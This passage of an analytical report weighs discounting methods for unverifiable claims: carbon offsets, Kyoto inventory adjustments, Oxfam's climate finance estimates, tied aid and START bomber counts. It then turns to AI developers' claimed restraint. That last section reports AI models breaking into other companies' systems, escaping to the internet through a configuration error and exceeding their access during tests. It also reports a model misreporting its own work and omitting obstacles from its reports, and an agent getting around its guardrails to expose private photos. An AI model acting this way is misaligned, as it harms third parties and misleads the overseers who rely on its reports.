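Suppose a group of projects claims 1,000 tonnes, and good evidence puts the additional amount somewhere between 300 and 600. The reviewer considers a tonne of over-crediting three times as bad as a tonne of under-crediting, and wants to keep the worst possible loss as small as it can be. If the reviewer issues x credits, the worst loss from over-crediting is 3(x − 300) and the worst loss from under-crediting is 600 − x. The two are equal when

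3(x − 300) = 600 − x, so x = 375.

Granting 375 credits limits the loss to at most 225, whether that number is too high or too low. The loss could reach 600 with no credit and 2,100 with full credit. A crediting rate of 0.375 is therefore defensible even though nobody knows the true share.

This number depends partly on how the reviewer weighs the two errors, not only on evidence. A reviewer who considered them equally bad would have issued 450 credits. But the weights are a policy judgment, like the tolerated risk in an uncertainty deduction, and the reviewer can state them so that others can dispute them separately from the evidence.

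The charge of arbitrariness is justified when the reviewer knows nothing about the project. If the additional amount could be anywhere from zero to 1,000 tonnes, the same calculation would give 250 credits. That figure looks as exact as 375, but it reflects only how much the reviewer dislikes each kind of error, and it would be the same for a wind farm, a forest or a fraudulent project.

Economists have tried to derive discounts in similar ways. Klemick (2012), in *What is the Optimal Offsets Discount under a Second-Best Cap & Trade Policy*, an EPA working paper, uses a simple theoretical model to ask what discount would be best. Groom and Venmans (2021), in *The social value of offsets*, take the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide and multiply it by a correction factor for how long an offset stores carbon, how additional it is and how likely it is to fail. If the factor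 were 0.5, it would take two offsets to make up for one tonne of emissions. Anyone who disagrees with the resulting discount can look for the assumption behind it.

### Pass-fail tests also need numbers

A pass-fail test also sets crediting rates, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, though a critic who accepts the argument so far might still prefer it because it avoids fractions. Giving full credit to every project that passes assumes that all of them are additional, which hardly anyone believes.

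Someone also has to choose the test's threshold. In the CDM, the threshold was a benchmark return, and Indian wind developers used hundreds of different benchmarks. Salzman and Weisbach describe another test at Verra, which runs the Verified Carbon Standard. A type of activity can qualify if its adoption is no more than 5% of its potential. Nothing about counterfactuals makes 5% a more natural limit than 3% or 10%.

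The critic can reply that if a project could only have gone ahead in full or not at all, it is either additional or not, so the correct credit is 0 or 1 and a credit of 0.375 is certain to be wrong. This is a good reason to prefer a pass-fail test when the reviewer has to judge a single claim and has strong evidence, but not when only a group's total credit matters.

Pass-fail tests also contain arbitrary choices, so a reviewer cannot avoid arbitrariness by refusing to give partial credit. But this does not make any particular discount less arbitrary.

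### Choosing the group

The defence of discounts based on group shares has a serious weakness, because every project belongs to many groups and the share of additional projects can differ between them. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Jangi is a CDM project, a wind farm, an Indian wind farm and a large wind farm in Gujarat, and the idea of a group share doesn't settle which of these groups should determine its discount.

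Knowing the share of additional projects in each of two groups may not help to estimate the share among projects that belong to both. Suppose that 20 of 100 large wind farms are additional, as are 70 of 100 wind farms built by first-time developers, and that ten farms belong to both groups. All ten could be additional, or none, so the two shares put no limits on the share for large farms built by first-time developers.

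Always choosing the narrowest group would compare the project with those most like it, but would leave the reviewer with little evidence. If half of a random sample of 400 projects are additional, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points. With a sample of 16, it is about 25 points. The narrowest possible group contains only the project itself, whose counterfactual the reviewer could not establish.

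The choice of group affects individual projects more than the total. Suppose 60 wind projects and 40 biogas projects each claim one tonne, and 6 of the wind projects and 24 of the biogas projects are additional. A common rate of 0.3 gives 30 credits for 30 additional tonnes. Separate rates of 0.1 for wind and 0.6 for biogas also give 30 credits, but each biogas project gets twice as much as under the common rate, and each wind project gets a third as much.

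This holds only while the same projects take part. If the additional biogas projects need at least half a credit per tonne to go ahead, all 24 will drop out at the common rate, while the additional wind projects may need very little credit and stay in. The programme would then give about 23 credits to the remaining 76 projects, though only 6 tonnes of their reductions would be real. A reviewer therefore has good reason to separate groups that differ both in their additional share and in how much credit they need.

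Pass-fail tests have the reference-class problem too. Salzman and Weisbach quote an American Carbon Registry rule that lets projects show they exceed common practice in the relevant industry and region. Whether a project does so can depend on how broadly one defines the industry and region. The problem is less visible inside such a test than in a published discount.

A reviewer can define the groups before seeing the claims, so that developers can't argue for whichever group suits them. The reviewer can also calculate the rate for several reasonable groups. The choice of group hardly matters if the rates run from 0.3 to 0.4, but if they run from 0.1 to 0.7, publishing only one would hide most of the uncertainty.

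Neither response helps much when a claim has few close counterparts. For OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the comparison group might be AI models that failed safety tests, products that companies delayed under public scrutiny, or OpenAI's own past releases. Before using any of these groups, a reviewer would need to know how many of the delays in that group would have happened without a safety commitment.

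### Worthless claims that still earn credit

Even a well-founded discount gives some credit to projects that had no effect. At a rate of 0.5, the owner of a forest that nobody would have cut down receives 50 credits for claiming 100 tonnes.

Worthless claims can be cheap to produce, which weakens the usual reply that the errors cancel because additional projects in the same group receive too little credit. Suppose a programme has 100 projects that each claim one tonne, half of them additional, and a crediting rate of 0.5. If the owners of 300 forests that were never at risk join and each claim one tonne, the programme issues 200 credits for the same 50 tonnes of real reductions. It would have to cut the rate to 0.125 to restore the balance, which could drive out the projects that needed the money. Salzman and Weisbach warn that the potential pool of non-additional offsets may be almost infinite,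 because every forest and farm could claim to store carbon.

A discount therefore needs a test that keeps out the most obviously worthless claims. Salzman and Weisbach describe how the Massachusetts Audubon Society, a conservation group, sold offsets for 9,700 acres of its land. California's regulator certified them because logging would have been legal, even though the society would almost certainly have conserved the land anyway. A reviewer who knew this should have refused the claim, because evidence about the owner outweighs an average for forests.

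Francois and Hamaide quote Schneider's point that discounting cannot replace additionality testing and can only compensate for its imperfections. They add that a uniform discount penalises all developers equally, so it gives none of them a reason to develop projects that are more clearly additional. Smaller discounts for projects with better evidence would restore some of that incentive, provided developers could not easily fake the evidence.

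### Credits that look certified

A discount can also make weak claims look more reliable than they are. A buyer who hears that a programme has "adjusted" its credits for additionality may assume that the remaining credits are sound. Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues expected CDM reforms to make the mechanism more credible even though, in their model, the effect on emissions was fairly small. If credibility improved more than the credits themselves did, buyers would trust them too much.

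Full credit has the same fault, only worse, because it implies that nothing needs correcting. But a discount is more honest only if people can see it. If a programme lowers a project's baseline and issues 70 credits instead of 100, the buyer sees 70 ordinary credits. Vrolijk and Phillips note that reductions excluded in this way are hard to count, because the programme never issues credits for them. If the programme instead issues 100 credits and lets the buyer use them to cover only 70 tonnes, both the claim and the discount are on record.

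Vrolijk and Phillips consider a discount at the point of use the easiest kind to introduce, but object that it abandons the principle that "a tonne is a tonne". Emissions trading relies on this principle because buyers can exchange credits freely only if all credits are worth the same. The objection is weaker where few of the credits are additional, because the credits then already represent different amounts of real reduction despite their equal face value.

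A reviewer who states a rate of 0.375 implies too much precision when the evidence supports only a range of 0.3 to 0.6. The reviewer could publish the range alongside the rate and say how much of the discount reflects doubt about additionality. A seller could still advertise the credits as certified, but a careful buyer could find out what the certificate meant.

### Why subsidies get more leeway

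Governments often pay for things that people would have done anyway. Salzman and Weisbach note that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, costs about $1.2 trillion a year and does not try to exclude those who would have bought insurance themselves. Few people call Medicare fraudulent for that reason, yet critics treat the same weakness as a fatal flaw in carbon offsets.

Salzman and Weisbach attribute this double standard to three differences in framing. Offsets look like promises by polluters, so a non-additional offset seems to break a promise, while a badly targeted subsidy only seems wasteful. Offsets also appear to prevent a harm, while subsidies appear to provide a benefit. Finally, offsets usually serve a numerical target that they can visibly miss, while many subsidies have no such target. They argue that each framing could apply to either policy. For example,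 a housing subsidy can aim to prevent homelessness, and a government can promise a fixed number of homes.

They are right that the descriptions are flexible, but one difference between subsidies and offsets doesn't depend on how they are described. A wasted subsidy only achieves less than it could, whereas a non-additional offset does harm because it lets the buyer emit more, as in the earlier example of Germany and the Cambodian plant.

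Salzman and Weisbach anticipate part of this objection. They imagine a property developer who replaces cheap housing with expensive housing and claims to make up for it with subsidised homes that would have been built anyway. The developer causes a loss, but only because the subsidised homes serve as offsets. The example therefore supports distinguishing payments that permit a harm from those that do not.

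That distinction affects how accurate a discount has to be. Suppose a government believes that half of its subsidised homes are additional and pays for 200 to gain 100. If the true share is 40%, it gains only 80 and falls short of its goal. A carbon programme that makes the same mistake accepts 200 tonnes of claimed reductions to offset 100 tonnes of emissions. Only 80 tonnes of the reductions are real, so total emissions rise by 20 tonnes, an increase the programme was supposed to prevent.

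Salzman and Weisbach themselves recommend ratios for offsets, such as two tonnes of stored carbon per credit if half the offsets are likely to be non-additional. They also welcome a move to treat offsets as contributions to the environment instead of a way to meet a net-zero target. A company that made such contributions would not use them to justify its own emissions, so a rough discount would do less harm.

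### Telling a reasoned discount from an arbitrary one

A reasoned discount has a stated purpose, which determines what evidence could show it to be wrong. If a rate of 0.8 is meant to make up for non-additional projects, evidence that only half of all the projects are additional shows that the rate is too high. If the rate is meant to reduce global emissions by a fifth of what the projects save, the same evidence shows that the programme needs a further discount for additionality.

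A discount should also change only when the relevant evidence changes. The Waxman-Markey haircut fails this test as an additionality discount, because the revised bill removed it for some years and kept it for others with no apparent difference in offset quality. The Clean Air Act's ozone ratios do better because they rise with the severity of the pollution, which fits the aim of cleaning up the worst areas fastest. That aim alone does not explain why the top ratio is 1.5 rather than 1.6.

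Another reviewer should be able to repeat the calculation from a published estimate of the additional share, the group it applies to, and the weight given to each kind of error. Two reviewers may still reach different rates, but they should be able to say whether they disagree about the evidence or the weights. If their only explanation is that one of them is more cautious, the rate depends on the reviewer's temperament.

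Finally, the discount has to do better than both full credit and no credit, judged by the same losses. The discount in the example with 375 credits easily does. With a range of 0 to 0.05 and the same weights, the best rate would be 0.0125, which would reduce the worst loss per 1,000 tonnes claimed only from 50, under no credit, to 37.5. A programme might sensibly refuse the whole group and save the cost of checking the claims.

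A proposal by Axel Michaelowa, which Francois and Hamaide describe, meets most of these conditions. At the end of each year, an independent team would estimate the share of non-additional credits in the CDM, and the Executive Board would apply the corresponding discount to all credits issued the following year. The discount would have a clear purpose and would change with the evidence. But investors would not know how many credits a project would earn over its lifetime, and Francois and Hamaide expect this uncertainty to deter them. Fixing the rate when a project registers would protect investors, but the discount would then stay the same even if later evidence showed it to be wrong.

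## International reviewers who correct self-reported figures

Michaelowa's independent team would have had power over the CDM's credits, but reviewers of a government's own figures usually have nothing to withhold, and the government may reject their corrections. The Kyoto Protocol was an exception because it let international reviewers replace a state's emissions figure with a more cautious one. Campaigners, researchers and arms negotiators have also used figures other than the reported ones to count states' efforts or weapons, with varying success.

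### Kyoto's power to replace a figure

The Kyoto Protocol capped the emissions of industrialised states from 2008 to 2012. Each state's cap depended on its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The state calculated its own base-year and later emissions, so it gained if it overestimated the first or underestimated the second.

UNFCCC (2000) summarises Article 5.2 of the protocol as requiring "appropriate adjustments" where a state had not used the agreed methods. An *adjustment* replaced the state's figure with one reviewers calculated. Under UNFCCC guidance from 2005, reviewers could make an adjustment only if the inventory was incomplete or departed from the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. They could also start the adjustment procedure if the state had explained its figures too poorly for anyone to check them.

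The UN climate secretariat chose the reviewers from experts whom states had nominated. They followed a fixed timetable:

1. Within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, the review team sent the state a list of all the problems it had found and marked those that would need an adjustment.
2. The state had six weeks to respond and could submit revised estimates.
3. If a problem remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment and send the state a draft report.
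4. The state had four weeks to comment and to accept or reject the adjustment.
5. If the state rejected it, the protocol's Compliance Committee decided.

A state therefore had two chances to answer before any dispute began. Reviewers called the list of problems the "Saturday paper". According to slides from UNFCCC (2020), a state could sometimes avoid a formal charge by answering this paper with a plan to solve the problem, and the next year's team would follow up on the plan.

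The team had to change as little as possible. If only one input was faulty, it replaced that input and kept the rest of the state's data. It usually tried the IPCC's simplest method first, which multiplies a quantity such as the number of cattle by a standard emission factor. Failing that, it could extend the state's earlier figures, use a related quantity such as population, or apply an average from similar countries whose own data had passed review. It then multiplied the result by a conservativeness factor.

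Suppose a state had a million cattle in both the base year and 2008, and the standard factor is 50 kilograms of methane per animal. The best estimate is then 50,000 tonnes in each year. Without any justification, the state uses 60 kilograms for the base year and 40 for 2008, so it reports a fall from 60,000 to 40,000 tonnes. The reviewers would replace these figures with the best estimate multiplied by a conservativeness factor, which for methane from cattle digestion is 0.89 in the base year and 1.12 in later years. This gives 44,500 tonnes for the base year and 56,000 for 2008, a rise of about a quarter instead of the claimed cut of a third.

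This severity supported the purpose of adjustments, which the guidance describes as an incentive for states to provide complete and accurate inventories. The guidance also says that adjustments do not replace a state's duty to prepare its own inventory. Reviewers adjusted figures in only one direction, leaving them alone if a state had overstated its current emissions or understated those of its base year. They could use another method if the standard calculation seemed too lenient or much too harsh, but had to justify it in their report.

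The report also had to give the original and adjusted figures, the reason for the change, the data and assumptions behind it, and ways the state could solve the problem. The adjusted figure then counted against the state's cap. Under draft UNFCCC rules, adjustments also affected a state's eligibility to use the protocol's trading mechanisms, including the CDM.

A state could recover what it had lost to an adjustment for 2008 or later by submitting a better estimate, no later than with its 2012 inventory. If reviewers accepted the estimate, it replaced the adjusted figure. If the state in the example did a proper study showing that its cattle emitted 45 kilograms each in 2008, its figure for that year would fall from 56,000 to 45,000 tonnes. The base-year figure would stay at 44,500, because adjustments to the base year became final when the cap did.

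### Did the threat work?

Most states avoided formal disputes. By November 2010, reviewers had published 38 reports on the initial reviews, which settled the states' caps. UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2010) notes that only three of these reports raised a *question of implementation*, the formal charge that a state might not be meeting its obligations. It explains that states had been able to resolve potential problems during the review.

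The number of states that faced a question of implementation doesn't show how many adjustments were made. A state that accepted an adjustment could finish its review without such a question, and a state could face one for other reasons, such as weaknesses in the institutions that prepared its inventory. It is also unclear how many corrections the threat of adjustment caused, because some states would probably have corrected their figures as soon as a reviewer pointed out a mistake. Reviews under the older UN climate convention covered many of the same inventories without any power to adjust them, so researchers could compare how often states corrected similar mistakes with and without the threat.

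A few states did face sanctions. Croatia was ineligible for the trading mechanisms from November 2009, and Bulgaria's eligibility was suspended in June 2010. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties*, which covers the following year, lists further proceedings on both countries and new ones on Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine. These cases also concerned questions of implementation, so they do not show how many states received adjustments.

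A dispute with Slovakia shows how the procedure worked when a state resisted. UNFCCC's *Decision on a Disagreement Whether to Apply Adjustments to Inventories* (2012) reports that reviewers who visited in August 2011 recommended 14 adjustments to Slovakia's figures for 2008 and 2009. Together they raised the country's emissions total by 0.8% in each year, from 48.2 million to 48.6 million tonnes in 2008.

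Nine of the adjustments concerned emissions from road transport, which Slovakia had calculated with a computer model without explaining the values it put in. The other five concerned industrial gases used in products such as foam, fire extinguishers and aerosols. Slovakia had reported that emissions of these gases did not occur. The reviewers thought this unlikely, because the activities that cause them were common in most developed countries and took place in neighbouring countries with similar economies.

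At Slovakia's request, the Compliance Committee's enforcement branch held a hearing in July 2012. Two outside experts, one of whom had been on the review team, advised the branch. After Slovakia explained its transport model, the experts agreed that the nine transport adjustments were no longer necessary, and the branch dropped them. Slovakia had objected that the other five adjustments ignored its national circumstances. The experts replied that reviewers could consider such circumstances if the state explained them adequately, and Slovakia then accepted all five.

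The threat of adjustments alone had not made Slovakia answer the reviewers' questions properly. The experts told the branch that Slovakia could have avoided the adjustments by doing so the first time. But Slovakia gave the missing explanation at the hearing, and the branch could accept it without deciding whether Slovakia had meant to hide anything.

The same review also raised doubts about the institutions that prepared Slovakia's inventory. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Non-compliance procedure of Slovakia under the Kyoto Protocol*, the branch found the country in non-compliance in August 2012 and gave it three months to address the problem. Slovakia kept its eligibility for the trading mechanisms and submitted a plan and progress reports. The UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Questions of Implementation* followed in July 2013, almost two years after the reviewers'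 visit.

Such disputes took up a lot of expert time for less than 1% of one country's emissions. UNFCCC warned in 2010 that calculating adjustments could cause teams to miss their strict deadlines. The secretariat was coordinating 41 reviews that year, and only ten included a visit to the country under review.

### Measurements, not counterfactuals

Kyoto's reviewers corrected measurements. They asked how much a state had emitted, and never how much it would have emitted without the protocol.

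The base year was an actual past year, not an estimate of what emissions would have been without climate policy. If a state's emissions fell because its heavy industry collapsed, as in much of eastern Europe after 1990, the state kept the full benefit as long as its figures were sound, because no adjustment could remove the part of the fall that climate policy had not caused.

Reviewers used neighbouring countries to judge whether Slovak fire extinguishers were leaking certain gases. Even this inference concerned something that had either happened or not, and Slovakia could in principle have proved the reviewers wrong with records of what it had imported and used.

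### Oxfam's count of climate finance

Rich countries promised in 2009 to increase their climate finance for developing countries to $100 billion a year by 2020. They never agreed how to count it. The charity Oxfam therefore publishes its own estimates, which credit only part of what donors report. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) counts $28 to $35 billion for 2022, compared with a reported total of $115.9 billion.

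Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, explain that Oxfam and its consultants arrive at such figures by applying one discount for how much of a project concerns the climate and another for how much of the money the donor gives away.

For the climate discount, Kowalzig and colleagues start from the donors' own labels. Donors mark a project 2 if climate action is its main objective and 1 if it is a significant but secondary one. Many donors then count a fixed percentage of the projects marked 1, ranging from 30% to 100% depending on the donor. In their low estimate, Kowalzig and colleagues apply the lowest percentages that any donor uses: 30% for projects marked 1, as in Canada and New Zealand, and 85% for those marked 2, as in Switzerland. In the high estimate, they usually apply 50% and 100%, or the donor's own percentage if that is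 lower.

Donors may find other donors' numbers harder to dismiss than numbers a campaign group has invented, but even donors' numbers are weak evidence of how much of a project serves the climate. Kowalzig and colleagues admit that the spread could also mean some donors count too little, but they consider this unlikely because donors are under pressure to report high totals.

The other discount applies to loans. Donors generally report these at full value, although they expect to be repaid. Kowalzig and colleagues count only the *grant equivalent*, which is the loan minus today's value of the expected repayments. Today's value depends heavily on the interest rate used to calculate it. Suppose a donor lends $100 million without interest, to be repaid in one sum after ten years. At a rate of 5%, the repayment is worth $61 million today, so the donor has given away $39 million. At 9%, the rate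 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses for the poorest countries, the repayment is worth $42 million and the gift is $58 million.

Kowalzig and colleagues object that the OECD's rates exceed what donors pay to borrow. They instead use each donor's borrowing costs plus a margin for the risk that the loan is never repaid. On this basis, an average concessional loan from one government to another had a grant equivalent of 34.2% in 2024. A $100 million loan of this kind for a project marked 1 would count as $10.3 million in the low estimate and, if the donor has no percentage of its own, $17.1 million in the high one. A $100 million grant for the same project would count as $30 million to $50 million.

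Donors reported $136.7 billion for 2024, but Kowalzig and colleagues counted $32.7 to $44.7 billion, or 24 to 33% of that. They gave no credit for private investment that public money had attracted or for export credits, which made up more than a quarter of the reported total. They gave the World Bank's main lending arm negative credit for its loans on ordinary terms, because it could expect to profit from them.

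These discounts do not correct for the counterfactual either. A government that would have given the same grant even without its climate promise still receives full credit for the effort.

Some of the rules also reward donors for claiming more. Two donors might give identical $100 million grants to projects marked 1, with one normally counting 30% of such funding and the other counting all of it. The first would be credited with $30 million in both estimates, and the second with up to $50 million. Kowalzig and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises cautious donors and say their method is unsuitable for comparing countries.

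A donor can also gain by withholding information. If it does not publish enough detail about its loans, Kowalzig and colleagues generally apply the average for other donors. Portugal's concessional loans in 2023 had a grant equivalent of 7.5%, compared with an average of 31.9%. If Portugal had not published the terms, it would have received about four times as much credit for those loans. Kyoto's reviewers would have replaced the missing data with a deliberately cautious figure.

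Donors have not adopted Oxfam's totals. Under the Paris Agreement, reporting the grant equivalents of climate finance is optional, which Kowalzig and colleagues attribute to "heavy resistance" from developed countries. Kowalzig and colleagues are critics, and donors may have had other reasons, such as the work of recalculating old loans.

Oxfam's way of presenting the discount probably does not help persuade donors. Kowalzig and colleagues say that the official figures are not necessarily wrong and follow the rules donors agreed on, but do not show the donors' real effort. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* turns this difference in definition into an accusation. A finance ministry that might discuss counting loans differently has less reason to do so once it is accused of misleading people.

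### A lower weight for tied aid

The Center for Global Development used a much simpler discount in the early editions of its Commitment to Development Index, a ranking of rich countries that began in 2003. *Tied aid* is aid that the recipient must spend on goods or services from the donor's country. David Roodman, who designed the index's aid component, counted tied aid at 80% of its value and partly tied aid at 90%.

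He based the discount on studies that found tying aid raised the cost of purchases by 15 to 30%. If tying raises costs by 25%, $100 million of tied aid buys what $80 million would buy on the open market, so a 20% discount is right. Cost increases of 15% and 30% would justify discounts of 13% and 23%.

This was a haircut in the sense used earlier. A donor whose companies offered the lowest prices lost the same 20% as one whose companies charged double. Donors could avoid the discount only by untying their aid, which the index was meant to encourage.

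Donors had no vote on the weight, but the discount could only lower their place in a ranking. It is hard to tell whether it changed their behaviour, because in 2001, before the first index appeared, the OECD's donor committee had recommended untying most aid to the poorest countries. A donor that untied its aid in 2005 may have been following that recommendation.

### Counting bombers under START

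The United States and the Soviet Union faced a verification problem when they negotiated START I, a 1991 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Ground crews can load or empty a bomber within hours, so an inspector who looks inside one learns what it is carrying that day but not what it would carry in a war.

The two governments therefore agreed on how many warheads each type of bomber would count as. Article III of the treaty counted an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as 10 warheads, though it was allowed to carry up to 20 such missiles, and a Soviet one as 8, though it was allowed to carry up to 16. These figures applied to up to 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could hold.

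These numbers came from bargaining rather than observed loadings, and the United States argued for lenient treatment of bombers. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled, so they are less suited to a surprise attack than missiles. The New START treaty of 2010 went further and counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. Counting the weapons on board would have given about zero, because neither country normally kept its bombers loaded, and counting the weapons they could carry would have given many hundreds.

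The rule affected the two sides about equally, although it counted 10 warheads for each American bomber and 8 for each Soviet one. Both figures were half of what the treaty allowed the bombers to carry. At the limits of 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft, the totals were 1,500 and 1,440 warheads. Each side could accept a count that was plainly wrong for any given aircraft because it gained about as much from the error as its rival did.

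### Why states accepted some corrections

The four practices differ most in who chose the numbers and what a state could do about them.

| Practice | Who chose the numbers | The state's chance to object | How to improve the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto adjustments | The parties to the protocol | Two written replies, then a hearing | Submit a better estimate |
| Oxfam's count | Oxfam and its consultants | No formal procedure | Give grants or cheaper loans |
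| Tied-aid weighting | A think tank | No formal procedure | Untie the aid |
| START bomber rules | The two governments | Negotiation before signing | Remove the bomber or convert it |

Published rules are probably necessary but clearly not sufficient, since all four practices had them. Such rules let a state work out in advance what penalty a gap in its evidence would bring. They also let others check the result and see that Oxfam's high estimate favours donors that count generously.

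The right of reply mattered in Slovakia's case because the reviewers' doubts were partly due to missing explanations. Without a hearing, nine adjustments that the reviewers no longer considered necessary would have stood. Winning on these made it easier for Slovakia to accept the other five, though the decision does not record whether this influenced its choice.

A common rulebook did not guarantee equal treatment. Separate teams reviewed different countries, and one might have been stricter than another. Under the guidance, they had to use similar methods for similar problems, and a draft decision by UNFCCC (2005) called for the lead reviewers to recommend ways to make adjustments more consistent. Even so, a wealthy state with a large statistics office could answer a list of questions within six weeks more easily than a small state could, so the same rule could put a poorly staffed ministry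 at a disadvantage even if its emissions figures were no worse.

An adjustment looked less like a punishment when a country could get it removed. Slovakia could remove a correction by explaining a model it already had. Under Oxfam's method, a donor has less to gain from better evidence about a project marked 1, because even if it proved that 80% of the money served the climate, it would still be credited with 30 to 50% under the standard percentages.

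For both practices that became part of official counts, states had also agreed to the rules before reviewers applied them. This may matter more than any of the features above. In 2005 a government could accept Kyoto's adjustment procedure without knowing whether it would ever face an adjustment, but a donor that accepts Oxfam's method today knows that its total will shrink. It is therefore hard to say how much of the acceptance came from fair procedures and how much from agreeing early.

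The stakes were also low in the one dispute described here. Slovakia gave way on part of a correction worth 0.8% of its emissions, which the experts called insignificant. A large state might react differently to a correction that made it miss its target, and any party could withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol with a year's notice. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its cap, though not because of a dispute over an adjustment.

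## What AI developers and governments claim as restraint

Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol could demand a state's data and replace its figures. Nobody has that power over AI developers, so outsiders mostly learn about restraint from the developers' own announcements. In 2026 those announcements concerned four things a developer can hold back: training, the release of a finished model, features or access to them, and spending on computing power (*compute*). Customers may notice a late release, but people outside the company have no evidence of a training run that never started.

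### Training

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI cited the July incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be capable of severe cyberattacks.

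OpenAI's pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. A company with no interest in restraint would probably have done much of this too, because its models had just attacked another business and might do so again. The hold on the large run is harder to explain as a repair, since OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended. But that evidence also has commercial value, because customers don't want models that exceed their instructions.

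A broader pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. The security failure could explain almost all of this pause.

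The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Neither newspaper mentions anyone outside OpenAI who checked that training had stopped.

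Anthropic made a similar claim on 31 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and that the company then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which models train, for "several weeks". Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed manual review or a better monitoring tool. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gives the same account, but it relies on Anthropic's post and so is not independent confirmation.

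Anthropic also describes an earlier slowdown, in April, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It says new environments had been arriving faster than it could vet them, messy code had accumulated, and its models had become attractive to well-resourced attackers. Those are also good business reasons, because environments that reward cheating produce a worse model and a stolen model is a lost asset.

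The company also paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. This alone should not count as restraint, because stopping a test removes a check on a model and holds the developer back only if training or release has to wait for the result.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's pause delayed any model. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped all its work. It suggests that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had just released, had finished training well before the pause. If so, the pause could only have delayed a later model.

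Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this promise in February 2026. The company still paused some training that summer, which suggests a limited pause did not depend on the promise.

### Release

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow the release of Astra. A White House official gave this claim some outside support, telling Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay. That confirms what OpenAI told the government, but not what it would have done otherwise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Axios had reported that the timing was unclear even before the delay. The delay was 24 days if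 OpenAI had originally intended to release Astra on 10 August, but only two days if it had intended 1 September.

Later that month the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had misreported its own work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. GPT-6.1 was due in October, so if GPT-6.2 replaced it, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a new version of Astra. If OpenAI had always intended to release GPT-6.2 in November, it skipped a version but did not delay the next one.

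The new model, GPT-6.2, also makes it harder to tell what OpenAI achieved by waiting. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which compares GPT-6.2 with the original GPT-6 Astra. The two performed similarly on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), but GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. Without the same test results for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI largely fixed the problem or decided to accept it.

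Financial pressure could explain either a delay or a hurried release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. Either an embarrassing release or falling behind a rival could have frightened investors.

Meta claims the longest delay, for Muse, a personal AI agent that carries out tasks for its user. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on 15 September that the company had held Muse back for "several months" to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) had covered the US launch a week earlier.

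The product may not have been ready. Paul's Reuters report on the launch describes internal posts from that week in which Meta employees flagged serious security flaws. In one case, an agent got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private photos. If testers were still finding such flaws at launch, earlier versions may have been unfit to sell.

Zuckerberg himself offers two commercial explanations for the delay: people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, and developers face significant liability if their models cause harm. He adds that Meta delayed Muse as part of its day-to-day work, without asking others to do the same. If he is right, Meta would have delayed the model even without any safety commitment, so the delay was not additional.

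### Features, access and compute

A developer can also release a model but restrict what people can do with it. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

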